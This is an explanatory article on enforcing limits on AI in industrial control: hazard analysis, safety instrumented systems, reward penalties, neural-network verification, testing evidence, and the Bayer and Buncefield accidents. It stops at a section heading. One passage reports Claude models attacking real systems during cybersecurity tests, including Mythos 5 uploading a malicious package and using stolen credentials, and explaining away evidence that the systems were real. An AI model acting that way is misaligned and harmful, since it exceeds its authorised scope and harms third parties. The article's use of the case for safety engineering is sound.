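# Design-time and runtime enforcement of limits on AI in industrial control

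## How is an industrial plant controlled, and where does AI come in?

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical conditions such as the temperature of a reactor, the pressure in a pipeline or the level in a tank. Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and water utilities depend on it, and in many of them a wrong command can burst a vessel or release poisonous material. Engineers used to write every rule that the control computers followed. Some plants now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models that learn from data, either to advise control room operators or to set temperatures, flows and pressures directly.

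An AI system in that position has to respect limits. Engineers can enforce these limits before the system runs, through how they build, train, verify and test it (design-time enforcement). They can also install a mechanism that monitors the system while the plant operates and blocks, changes or replaces commands that would break a limit (runtime enforcement). How much either approach helps depends on what the AI can affect in the plant and what else is between its commands and the process.

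### From the valve to the control room

A single tank is enough to show the layers. It holds a flammable liquid, has a floor area of 2 square metres, and must not be filled above 3.0 m. An AI system sets the inflow between 0 and 0.10 cubic metres per second. The inlet valve takes 20 seconds to move between fully open and fully closed. The liquid leaves through an outlet that may block. If it does, the level at full inflow rises by 0.10 ÷ 2 = 0.05 m per second, so a tank filled to 2.0 m reaches the limit in 20 seconds.

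The field devices, here a level sensor, a flow meter and the inlet valve, are closest to the liquid. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, connects them into a control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the loop in its 2023 guide to the security of such systems. The sensor sends a measurement to the controller, the controller computes a command from the measurement and a set point (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve carries out the command. If the set point is 2.0 m and the sensor reads 1.8 m, the PLC opens the valve somewhat, takes the next reading and corrects, in a cycle that lasts from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also nest. The level loop may compute only a target flow, say 0.04 cubic metres per second, while a faster inner loop moves the valve until the flow meter reads that value.

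Large plants have many such loops. A distributed control system (DCS) connects the local controllers at one site to a supervisory server, which sends them set points and collects their readings. Pipelines, power grids and other scattered installations use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software for much the same purpose, where the control centre may poll its remote stations only every 5 or 60 seconds. Operators watch and adjust the process from screens, and a database called a historian stores past measurements. The programmable controllers and the DCS make up the basic control system, which runs the process in normal operation.

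Engineers commonly number these layers from 0 to 5, after a scheme known as the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. (Operational technology means computers that measure or act on the physical world.)

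| Level | In the tank plant | Examples of AI from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, flow meter, inlet valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC that positions the valve | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | DCS server, operators' screens | Early detection of equipment faults |
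| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, planning | Language models and AI agents for business workflows, analysis of plant data |

### The separate safety system

Sensors stick, programs contain errors, and an AI may send a command that no engineer foresaw. Plants with serious hazards therefore often have a second system, the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. For the tank, this system would consist of a second level sensor, a small dedicated controller, and a shut-off valve upstream of the inlet valve. When the level gets too high, the shut-off valve closes, whatever the basic control system commands.

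A separate safety system gives little protection if one fault can disable both it and the control system, as happens when they share a level sensor and the sensor sticks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also warns about shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures. According to NIST, safety systems historically had no connection to the rest of the plant's controls. Some newer products let the two exchange data or combine them in one device, but the safety part must still comply with IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Its second edition, IEC (2016), covers these systems from specification to maintenance.

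The International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), defines functional safety, the discipline behind these systems, as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. One example, from the *IEC61508 Guide*, is a thermal sensor that cuts the power to a motor before it overheats. Heat-resistant windings would also make the motor safer, but they aren't an example of functional safety because they don't respond to inputs.

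A safety function is defined by the hazardous event it must prevent, and instruments are one way to perform it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), identical in content to the international guidance of 2003, gives the example of a pressure vessel. The safety function is to keep the vessel below 100 bar, and the instruments perform it by closing a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure reaches 100 bar. For the tank, the safety function is to keep the level from exceeding 3.0 m. A shut-off valve that closes at some lower level could perform it, and an overflow pipe might do so without any electronics.

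Each safety function that instruments perform also has a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work. For functions that act only occasionally, the grade corresponds to the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the function fails when it has to act. IEC gives the grades as risk reduction factors, and a wall chart from the instrument maker PR electronics gives the matching probabilities.

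| SIL | Risk reduction factor | Average probability of failure on a demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

In an IEC example, an accident would kill one person about every 10 years if there were no safety function. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly.

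That calculation depends on the rate of demands. If a new AI controller pushed the same process to its safety threshold once a year instead of once in 10 years, the same safety function, with unchanged hardware and SIL, would fail to prevent an accident about every 80 years. In its guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards therefore tells operating companies to review the demand rate during the system's life, and to consider a different SIL if demands come more often than the designers assumed. The quality of the everyday controller thus affects safety even where there is a separate safety system.

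HSE sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. Most safety functions in the process industry operate in demand mode, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). In demand mode, as defined by IEC (2003), a dangerous failure of the safety function creates a potential hazard only if the process or the basic control system also fails. In continuous mode, the failure alone creates a potential hazard unless someone acts to prevent it. An AI controller could end up operating in continuous mode without anyone having planned it. HSE lets an ordinary control system claim a failure rate no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If designers need a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable, HSE's rule makes the controller a safety-related system, and they have to engineer it as one.

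A SIL also covers systematic failures as well as worn-out hardware. Systematic failures, such as a missing requirement or a software error, recur whenever the same circumstances do. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents that involved control systems. The primary cause was specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, changes after commissioning in 20%, and operation and maintenance in 15%. The sample is small and does not cover AI, but in roughly two thirds of the incidents, the primary cause was already in the system before it entered service.

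### Where an AI system can sit

An AI that advises operators sends nothing to the process. On the tank, it might recommend an inflow of 0.03 cubic metres per second, and a person decides whether to enter the figure. CISA calls such systems passive and suggests that plants run their recommendations through the existing procedure for approving changes. Koelemij (2026) cautions in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that advice still carries risk because it influences how operators read alarms, what they repair first and which targets they pursue.

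Closer to the process, an AI can choose set points. The tank's AI picks a set point for the inflow, and the PLC moves the valve to deliver it. Because the PLC still runs the conventional control loop, the AI can take seconds or minutes over each choice, and the PLC can reject a set point outside the permitted range.

An AI can also take over the control loop, reading the sensors and setting the valve position in every cycle. Then no conventional controller smooths out a bad command, and a late command may be as harmful as a wrong one. CISA notes that AI systems may fail to meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, and it urges caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

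Language-model agents are harder to place because their role depends on the tools they are given. A large language model produces text in response to a prompt. When it works as an agent, the surrounding software also gives it a list of functions, called tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to use, and the software runs the function and returns the result. One tool might read the tank's level from the historian, and another might write a new inflow to the PLC. With only the reading tool, the agent is an adviser. With the writing tool as well, it can change the process as any AI that chooses set points can, but its output is less repeatable because engineers usually build randomness into language models, as CISA points out. In late 2025 CISA placed these models mostly on business networks, and judged that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants.

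Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, distinguishes what an AI is capable of from what it has the authority to change, and argues that the risk comes from the combination. A model that understands reactors perfectly but can only write reports concerns him less than a mediocre one that can move a set point. His essay presents an argument rather than data. He insists that an AI system should have no means of changing shutdown logic or trip settings, or of bypassing the safeguards meant to catch its mistakes.

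### Boundaries and their enforcement

A boundary is a limit on an AI system's behaviour. It can apply to the state of the process, the commands the AI may send, or the conditions under which the AI may act. For the tank, the state boundary is the maximum level of 3.0 m, and the command boundary is the range of inflows from 0 to 0.10 cubic metres per second. A boundary on conditions might let the AI set the inflow only while the level sensor passes its self-test, with the PLC otherwise returning to a fixed program. CISA similarly recommends that plants define thresholds for falling back to control without AI.

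A plant can stay within one boundary and still cross another. An inflow of 0.10 cubic metres per second is always a permitted command, but with the outlet blocked it fills an empty tank to 3.0 m in 60 seconds. Any safeguard meant to keep the level below 3.0 m has to act before the level gets there, because a fully open valve takes 20 seconds to close and continues to admit liquid during that time.

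Enforcement also requires the ability to intervene, whereas runtime monitoring need only involve watching a system in operation and reporting violations. NIST similarly describes a typical monitoring system as having no direct connection between its sensors and any actuator; a human analyses the readings. Plants have long had both kinds of equipment, and HSE's guidance describes each. An alarm alone only monitors a boundary, since it alerts operators to a high level and leaves the response to them. Trips and interlocks enforce the boundary. A trip closes the valve when the level crosses a threshold, and an interlock prevents a hazardous command from taking effect, for instance by keeping the inlet closed while the outlet is shut.

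Engineers can enforce the same limit at both design time and runtime. To cap the inflow, they can build the AI model so that its final step keeps every output between 0 and 0.10, and also program the PLC to reduce any larger value to 0.10. To enforce the maximum level, they can penalise high levels while the model trains in a simulator, then test it against thousands of simulated blockages, and still fit a trip to the real tank. They design the trip in advance too, but it counts as runtime enforcement because it acts on the tank's current level and can overrule the command. Training and testing protect the tank to the extent that the real plant behaves like the simulated one, while the trip depends on a sensor that reads correctly and a valve that closes in time.

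## What can be settled about an AI controller before it runs?

Before an AI controller controls a real process, engineers can analyse the hazards, restrict the conditions under which it may operate, train or build the model to respect limits, prove mathematical properties of it, and test it. Some of these methods give a result for every possible command, while others give only an average over simulated runs. Nearly all of them depend on a description of the plant written or measured beforehand.

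### Hazards, limits and the operating domain

Hazard analysis comes first because it produces the limits that the other methods use. Engineers list the ways the process could cause harm, estimate the risk of each, and decide what has to prevent it. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) splits that risk into four factors: how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to lead to a critical event, how likely it is that nothing brings the event under control, and how likely severe harm then is. The product of the four has to stay below an acceptable rate. Suppose the tank's AI calls for full inflow at a high level once a year, the outlet is blocked on one of those occasions in 10, the trip fails one time in 100, and someone is close enough to be hurt half the time. That gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005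 injuries a year, or one in 2,000 years.

The analysis also turns physical limits into operating limits. If the flow falls evenly during the 20 seconds that the tank's inlet valve takes to close, another 1.0 cubic metre enters, which raises the level by 0.5 m when the outlet is blocked. To keep the level below 3.0 m, the valve has to start closing at 2.5 m at the latest, and somewhat earlier to allow for sensor error. The 2.5 m limit follows from the floor area, the valve and the maximum inflow, so it applies to any controller, whether or not it uses AI. Fraunhofer IKS's *How constraint-aware models can make industrial operations safe and efficient* gives an example of similar limits in a petrochemical plant, where the controller should produce as much petrol as possible using little energy while keeping temperature and pressure within bounds.

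AI adds hazards that arise even when no component has failed. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical chain in which gaps in the training data make the model less robust, and the model then produces a wrong output in a situation the data did not cover. For example, a tank controller trained only on thin liquids might misjudge how slowly a thick one drains. The paper is about car motors and road-vehicle standards, but nothing in the chain is specific to cars.

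Such gaps are one reason to define an operating domain, the set of conditions under which a system was designed and assessed to work safely. For the tank, it might include outflows from 0 to 0.08 cubic metres per second, a valve that closes within 20 seconds, a sensor error of at most 2 cm, and a named list of liquids. Scholz and colleagues recommend starting with a coarse domain for the whole system and refining it for each part, down to the AI model, whose domain guides the choice of training data and tests. In their system, a neural network replaces the sensor that measures a motor's rotor position, but only at higher speeds. Engineers can use an operating domain to see where their evidence applies, but defining one does not by itself keep the plant inside it.

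### Limits in training

Many AI controllers learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error usually done in a simulator. The program tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts the model to increase the reward. Designers usually include a limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the process crosses it. For instance, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains some comparison controllers with a penalty of 1 for each step outside the allowed states and others with a penalty of 1,000.

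A controller that is penalised for exceeding a limit may still exceed it if doing so raises its total score. Suppose a tank's controller gets 1 point for every metre of liquid above 3.0 m, and the penalty is a weight *w* times the square of the excess *e*. The total, *e* − *we*², is highest at *e* = 1/(2*w*). With a weight of 10, the best-scoring controller overfills the tank by 5 cm. With a weight of 1,000 it overfills by half a millimetre, and no finite weight brings the excess to zero. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that smooth penalties typically match the true limit only as the weight goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a kink at the limit can match it exactly at a finite weight, under additional conditions. Large weights also make training noisier and can leave the controller too cautious to be useful.

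A more formal alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which counts violations separately from the reward. The goal is to find the controller with the highest reward whose expected violations do not exceed a threshold. If the threshold for the tank is 0.001 overfills per run, a controller that overfills it once in 1,000 runs passes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) states that this gives only a statistical guarantee and does not prohibit individual violations. Setting the threshold to zero does not solve the problem in practice, because existing methods then either still violate the limit or respect it but perform very poorly, according to *SB-TRPO* (2025). In process control, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge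 and reports that practitioners mostly fall back on penalties.

Hard constraints are more natural in model predictive control, where the controller repeatedly predicts the process some steps ahead and picks the best commands that keep the prediction within limits. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), which combines this method with reinforcement learning, gives the example of a concentration limit of 2.4 moles per litre. The controller's predictions may exceed the limit by a bounded amount, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The paper notes that these constraints and penalties do not guarantee that the real plant stays within the limit, because the predictions leave out the disturbances that affect it.

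### Limits built into the model

Engineers can also give a model a structure that makes some violations impossible. The simplest case is a final step that limits every output, like the cap on the tank's inflow. As long as the software runs correctly, this step keeps every output within the command boundary, even for inputs that weren't in the training data.

The level is harder to bound, because it depends on the plant as well as on the command. But a limit on commands, combined with some physics, can still limit how fast the level changes. With the inflow capped, a tank at 1.0 m needs at least 40 seconds to reach 3.0 m, whatever the AI does. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the same kind of argument for an emergency-braking system. The network's output can never fall below zero braking, so in the worst case drag alone slows the car. If drag alone would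 stop the car in time, its position can be proved safe without analyzing the network.

More complex rules are hard to build into a controller. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to work on deep learning with logical constraints, but the guarantee is only probabilistic, so a single output may still break the rule.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification tries to prove that a property of a finished network holds for every input in a given range, whereas testing checks only chosen inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading tool does this. The tool replaces each curved or kinked part of the calculation with straight lines that enclose it, then computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the result. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits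 the range into smaller pieces and tries again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time allowed.

A two-neuron controller for the tank illustrates the steps. It commands full inflow up to a level of 2.75 m, less and less above that, and none from 2.80 m. It sends a command every second, and the plant model assumes that the valve responds immediately. With the outlet blocked, full inflow raises the level by 0.05 m in a second. The verifier has to show that from any level between 0 and 3.0 m, the next level is at most 3.0 m.

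1. The first bound combines the highest level with the highest inflow: 3.0 + 0.05 = 3.05 m. This decides nothing, since the two never occur together.
2. The verifier splits the range at 2.80 m. From the lower part, the next level is at most 2.80 + 0.05 = 2.85 m.
3. In the upper part the inflow is zero, so the level stays where it is, at 3.0 m or less.

Every next level lies in the range assumed at the start of the proof, so the proof covers any length of time. The proof is correct, but the real tank would still overflow because its valve takes 20 seconds to close. The valve command starts to fall when the level reaches 2.75 m, but another 0.5 m of liquid enters after that, raising the level to about 3.25 m. The engineers would have to add the valve's position to the plant model before a verifier could find the overflow.

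Other proofs concern stability, meaning that the process returns to its set point. They usually rely on a Lyapunov function, which is somewhat like stored energy and is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere. If the function shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the process settles at the set point. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a neural network as this function and builds it to be positive away from the set point, so only the shrinking has to be verified. Li and colleagues extend such proofs to processes with disturbances that stay within a stated bound. For processes modelled in continuous time, they leave out a small region around the set point, so the proof shows that the process enters this region but not that it settles at the set point.

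In the case closest to a process plant, *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a neural network that chooses antibiotic doses. The amount of drug in the blood rises with each dose and falls as the body removes it, much like the level in a tank that is filled and drained. The paper proves a property of the network which implies that automated dosing never takes a patient above the therapeutic range, however long treatment lasts.

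All these proofs need a model of the plant, which does not always come from known physics. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) builds a controller from measurements of the plant and verifies it in an example with three state variables (the numbers that describe the plant at a given moment). In one benchmark for flying robots, the plant model is a small neural network trained to imitate the robot's motion. The proof then applies to that network, and engineers need separate evidence of how closely the network matches the robot.

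### How large a controller and plant can be

Akinwande and colleagues tested their verifier and five others on nine systems, including cars, a pendulum, an aircraft and a spacecraft, but no process plants. The systems have 2 to 12 state variables, and their controllers have about 50 to 500 neurons. Of the 12 properties tested, four were false. The new verifier proved six of the remaining eight, taking between half a second and 14 minutes on a desktop computer. No tool settled the other two, which concern a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four. The proofs cover 20 to 50 time steps, which is 5 seconds for the car that keeps its distance.

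In these tests, most of the imprecision came from the plant's equations rather than the network. In one case with 500 neurons, only seven could switch between on and off within the range examined, and the rest behaved like simple arithmetic. Chemical reactors would probably be difficult to analyze because their equations include reaction rates, which tend to rise exponentially with temperature.

The annual competition for such tools gives a similar picture. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of nine control tasks with 2 to 6 state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Another benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, but it is an image classifier, and the tools only have to check whether small changes to given pictures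 alter the label. That is much easier than proving something for every state of a plant. A language model with several billion parameters is about a million times larger than the networks in the control tasks, so a comparable proof is unlikely for the language-model agents that some plants might connect to their controls.

Verifiers also have bugs. The winning tool in 2026 solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The fourth-place tool solved 2,637 and gave 94 such answers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. They also point out that many verifiers treat numbers as exact, although computers round them, which can change the verdict for a state very close to the limit. Adding a margin of a few millimetres to the tank's limit would deal with that.

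### How much testing is enough?

Engineers can test a controller without equations describing it, so testing works for networks of any size. They usually begin in a simulator, where an overflow does no damage, and then move to hardware. The motor network of Scholz and colleagues, for example, ran on a single test motor with a speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute. They say that this does not represent a full automotive system, and that larger motors would need retraining and new validation.

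A failed test refutes a safety claim, but passed tests are weaker evidence that the claim is true. The developers of the emergency-braking system, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), for example, divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations in each. In 3,868 cells, no simulation failed, but an attempt to prove the system safe did not succeed. Akinwande and colleagues later proved 1,116 of these cells safe and left the other 2,752 unresolved.

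A test without dangerous failures can put an upper bound on their rate. If these failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, this probability must be at most 5%. *rT* must then be at least ln 20, or about 3, so the test must run for about 3/*r* hours without a failure.

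| Dangerous failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Continuous operation of one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

The second row is the best rate that HSE allows anyone to claim for an ordinary control system. One failure in a million hours is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, two grades in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. For functions that work continuously or under high demand, SIL 1 covers rates from one failure in 100,000 hours down to one in a million, and SIL 2 covers rates from there down to one in 10 million. A test of 3 million hours without a failure would therefore only just bring a controller to the threshold of SIL 2. With one failure, the test would have to last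 about 4.7 million hours.

When a model changes, the count of operating hours restarts, unless engineers can show that the change has no effect on dangerous failures. Scholz and colleagues likewise want the safety assumptions reviewed with every model update. A company that retrains its controller every month collects about 730 hours on each version. Even with no failures, that supports only the claim that dangerous failures occur less than once in about 240 hours.

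Parallel operation and simulation can shorten the wait. A hundred identical plants would accumulate 3 million hours in 3.4 years, if they all ran the same model under comparable conditions. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time would need about four months, but its hours count only to the extent that it reproduces the real plant, including the rare events that cause accidents.

Engineers can also stage the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. If they block the tank's outlet about 300 times and the tank never overflows, they can be 95% confident that the controller fails in fewer than 1 in 100 blockages. If the outlet blocks once a year in operation, that means less than one overflow from this cause every 100 years, or about 880,000 hours. A few weeks of tests can therefore provide nearly as much evidence as 300 years of operation. The calculation is only valid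 for blockages that resemble the staged ones, and it doesn't cover causes of overflow that nobody thought to stage.

### How completely can engineers describe a plant in advance?

Hess and colleagues argue that this last gap cannot be closed in an "open environment", their term for one with scenarios, objects and events that the designers did not anticipate. Their example is road traffic, where pedestrians, other drivers, weather and damaged roads combine in more ways than anyone can list. The specification is therefore incomplete, and testing cannot make up for this because the missing cases are rare and numerous. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of tests.

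Hess and colleagues argue that learned controllers make the problem worse. Much of such a controller's behavior comes from its training data and appears in no specification that an engineer could review. Cases at the edges of the operating domain are often dangerous, but data on them are scarce and expensive. The networks are hard to interpret, so engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting them, and conditions may drift away from the training data after the controller enters service. Hess and colleagues conclude that plants and vehicles with learned controllers need provable safety mechanisms at runtime.

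Much of this argument relies on roads, but many industrial plants are far more closed. Their vessels, pipes and valves are on drawings, and the operating company chooses the raw materials and can refuse to run the process outside the conditions it has studied. Hess and colleagues themselves accept that in a closed environment, designers can specify all scenarios in advance and ensure safety for each.

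Engineers do not have to list every scenario if they can bound the effects. The tank's outlet may block because of rust, ice, a closed valve or a forgotten rag. In each case the outflow is at least zero and the inflow is at most 0.10 cubic metres per second, so the 2.5 m limit covers all of them, including causes that nobody has imagined. For a small, well-understood process with a small network, engineers can therefore prove how the controller will behave, which is an advantage over traffic, where car makers have to rely on miles driven.

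But the bounds are also assumptions, and plant engineers get specifications wrong too. Faulty specification was the most common primary cause in HSE's study of control-system incidents. The tank's 2.5 m limit is safe against every possible fault in the outlet, but it fails if a driver connects a hose to a second inlet that was missing from the drawing.

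## Why can a boundary set at design time fail in operation?

The tank's 2.5 m limit is wrong because the drawing omits an inlet. A correct limit can also fail if nothing enforces it. Runtime enforcement directly solves only this second problem, by adding a device that imposes the limit. A wrong limit needs better analysis, because the device will hold the process to whatever limit engineers give it.

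At a Bayer CropScience chemical plant in West Virginia, one vessel first had a minimum temperature that was too low and later had a correct one that operators did not follow. The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide made at the plant, by letting it decompose in hot solvent. If the solvent was too cool, methomyl accumulated and could later decompose all at once, releasing heat and gas. The designers set the minimum at 85 °C, but early runs showed that methomyl did not break down adequately at that temperature, so even a device that enforced the limit perfectly would not have helped. Later studies led to a new minimum of 135 °C. On 28 August 2008, operators fed methomyl into the vessel while it was cold, and the vessel exploded, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in *Pesticide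 Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

A boundary set at design time can fail in operation for at least five reasons: it may exist only on paper, the process may leave its operating domain, someone may disable a safeguard, the AI or the plant may change after the assessment, or permitted steps may add up to a dangerous sequence. The industrial accidents described here did not involve AI, but an AI controller would depend on the same kinds of sensors, interlocks and procedures.

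### Limits that no device imposes

If the tank's manual says that the inlet valve must start closing at 2.5 m, the limit holds only as long as everyone who sends commands knows and follows it. A limit set through a reward has a similar weakness. The penalty for high levels shapes the AI model during training, but the software usually stops calculating the reward once training ends, so the penalty can't detect or block violations after that.

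The Bayer plant had a limit of this kind on methomyl concentration. The vessel's relief system, which releases excess pressure, could handle at most 1%. The operating procedure mentioned at least five times the need to control the concentration, and the hazard analysis called for regular samples of the residue that fed the vessel. But the procedure did not require these samples, and the pipework had no point for taking them. Operators did sample the liquid one step upstream. Over two days, four samples showed up to 4% methomyl, eight times the limit at that point, and CSB found that the staff did not act on the results. Laboratory analysis also took more than an hour, which was too slow to stop operators from overcharging the vessel.

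A prompt may also describe a limit that the equipment does not enforce. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also judges the models' behaviour misaligned, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and took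 harmful actions to complete their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer evidence, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often an AI would misbehave in a plant, but they do show that telling a model it has no network access cannot replace disconnecting it from the network.

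### When the process leaves its operating domain

A device can enforce a limit reliably and still fail to protect the plant if the plant no longer matches the description engineers used to calculate the limit. Suppose wear makes the tank's inlet valve take 30 seconds to close instead of 20. About 1.5 cubic metres then enter while it closes, raising the level by 0.75 m. A trip that starts closing the valve at exactly 2.5 m works as designed, yet the level reaches 3.25 m. The limit was right when the plant was new, but it would now have to be 2.25 m.

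A new feedstock may mislead the AI without changing the limit. If the AI trained on thin liquids, it may make mistakes with a thicker one, but a trip can catch them because the 2.5 m limit remains correct as long as the valve still closes in 20 seconds. Runtime enforcement can therefore compensate for drift in the process behavior the AI learned, but not for drift in the quantities used to set the limit, unless someone measures them and updates the limit.

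CISA lists drift among the risks of AI in industrial plants. Models may become less accurate when they receive data unlike their training data or when the production process changes. CISA advises plants to set safe operating bounds that reveal such drift, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. For the tank, a simple version would time each valve closure and alert the engineers when it takes longer than 20 seconds. The plant can also change in the much shorter time between the AI's decision and its effect.

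The data a model receives can change even if the process does not. When Bayer replaced its control system in 2008, at least one level display changed from the percentage full to a total quantity. Operators attached conversion sheets to their consoles, but some sheets were not ready in time for the start-up, and one operator told CSB that they were "pretty much guessing" the amounts of solvent. A person can notice that 900 is not a percentage, but a model trained on percentages would process a reading of 900 as a percentage far outside its training data and still output a command, unless other software rejected the input.

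The composition of the feed changed too. One upstream valve was missing and another was broken, which upset the balance of solvents. Methomyl that should have crystallised stayed dissolved, so the residue fed to the vessel contained up to 40% methomyl, compared with about 22% normally. The vessel had interlocks for temperature, pressure and circulation but none for concentration, so the feed could move far outside the operating domain without any interlock responding to the change itself.

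### Disabled safeguards

The temperature interlock on the Bayer vessel should have kept the feed valve closed until the solvent reached a minimum temperature. More than one operator told the CSB that the heater could only reach about 130 °C, 5 degrees below that minimum. During earlier start-ups, some operators had therefore bypassed the interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool, opened the feed valve by hand, and let the heat of the reaction warm the solvent the rest of the way. Bypassing the interlock required a password that the operators did not have, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass safeguards that hindered their work.

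In August 2008 the operators bypassed the interlock again, but this time the vessel was almost empty and nobody had heated it. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed, so the feed did not mix properly. When the temperature began to climb that evening, the control room operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed. All the heat came from decomposing chemicals. About four hours later, the gas overwhelmed the relief system and the vessel burst.

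Bayer's hazard analysis had relied on this interlock, concluding without supporting evidence that it would "function as intended", and the 2005 review decided that the vessel needed no further protection. John Bresland, the chairman of the CSB, told the US House of Representatives that Bayer's managers and engineers had known about the bypassing for a long time, but according to the agency's final report, management was so far removed from operations that it was unaware of it. Either way, the company had an earlier warning. After an explosion killed a worker in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks.

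Even occasional bypassing can undo most of a safeguard's benefit. In the earlier calculation for the tank, the trip fails on one demand in 100, and one injury is expected in about 2,000 years. If operators bypass the trip 10% of the time, it fails on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 of demands, or about one in nine, and the expected interval between injuries falls to about 180 years. This assumes demands are equally likely whether or not the trip is bypassed, but at Bayer the operators bypassed the interlock during start-ups, when they needed it most.

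Safeguards can also be disabled unintentionally. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank overflowed with petrol on 11 December 2005. The Competent Authority, made up of Britain's major-hazard regulators, describes the causes in *Buncefield*. The tank had a gauge that showed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms. A separate switch, set at a higher level, was supposed to close the inlet valves automatically. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., and none of the alarms sounded because all three depended on its reading. The switch also failed to respond. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the maintenance contractor had not fitted one, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. The tank began to overflow at 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

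The gauge had stuck intermittently since August, and the depot had operated tanks for months without working high-level switches, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). An AI controller that relied on the same gauge would have received a constant level reading for two and a half hours while the tank filled. It could have detected the fault only by comparing the level with another measurement, such as the incoming flow.

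In both accidents, the safeguards' limits were sound, but runtime enforcement failed because the device was disabled. Adding another device helps only if people cannot switch it off or leave it broken without anyone noticing. Safeguards that trip needlessly give operators another reason to bypass them. An AI agent could also bypass safeguards if it had the necessary access. An agent using Bayer's control screens would have had the kind of access Koelemij wants to deny to AI systems, because a supervisor was already logged in.

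### Changes after the assessment

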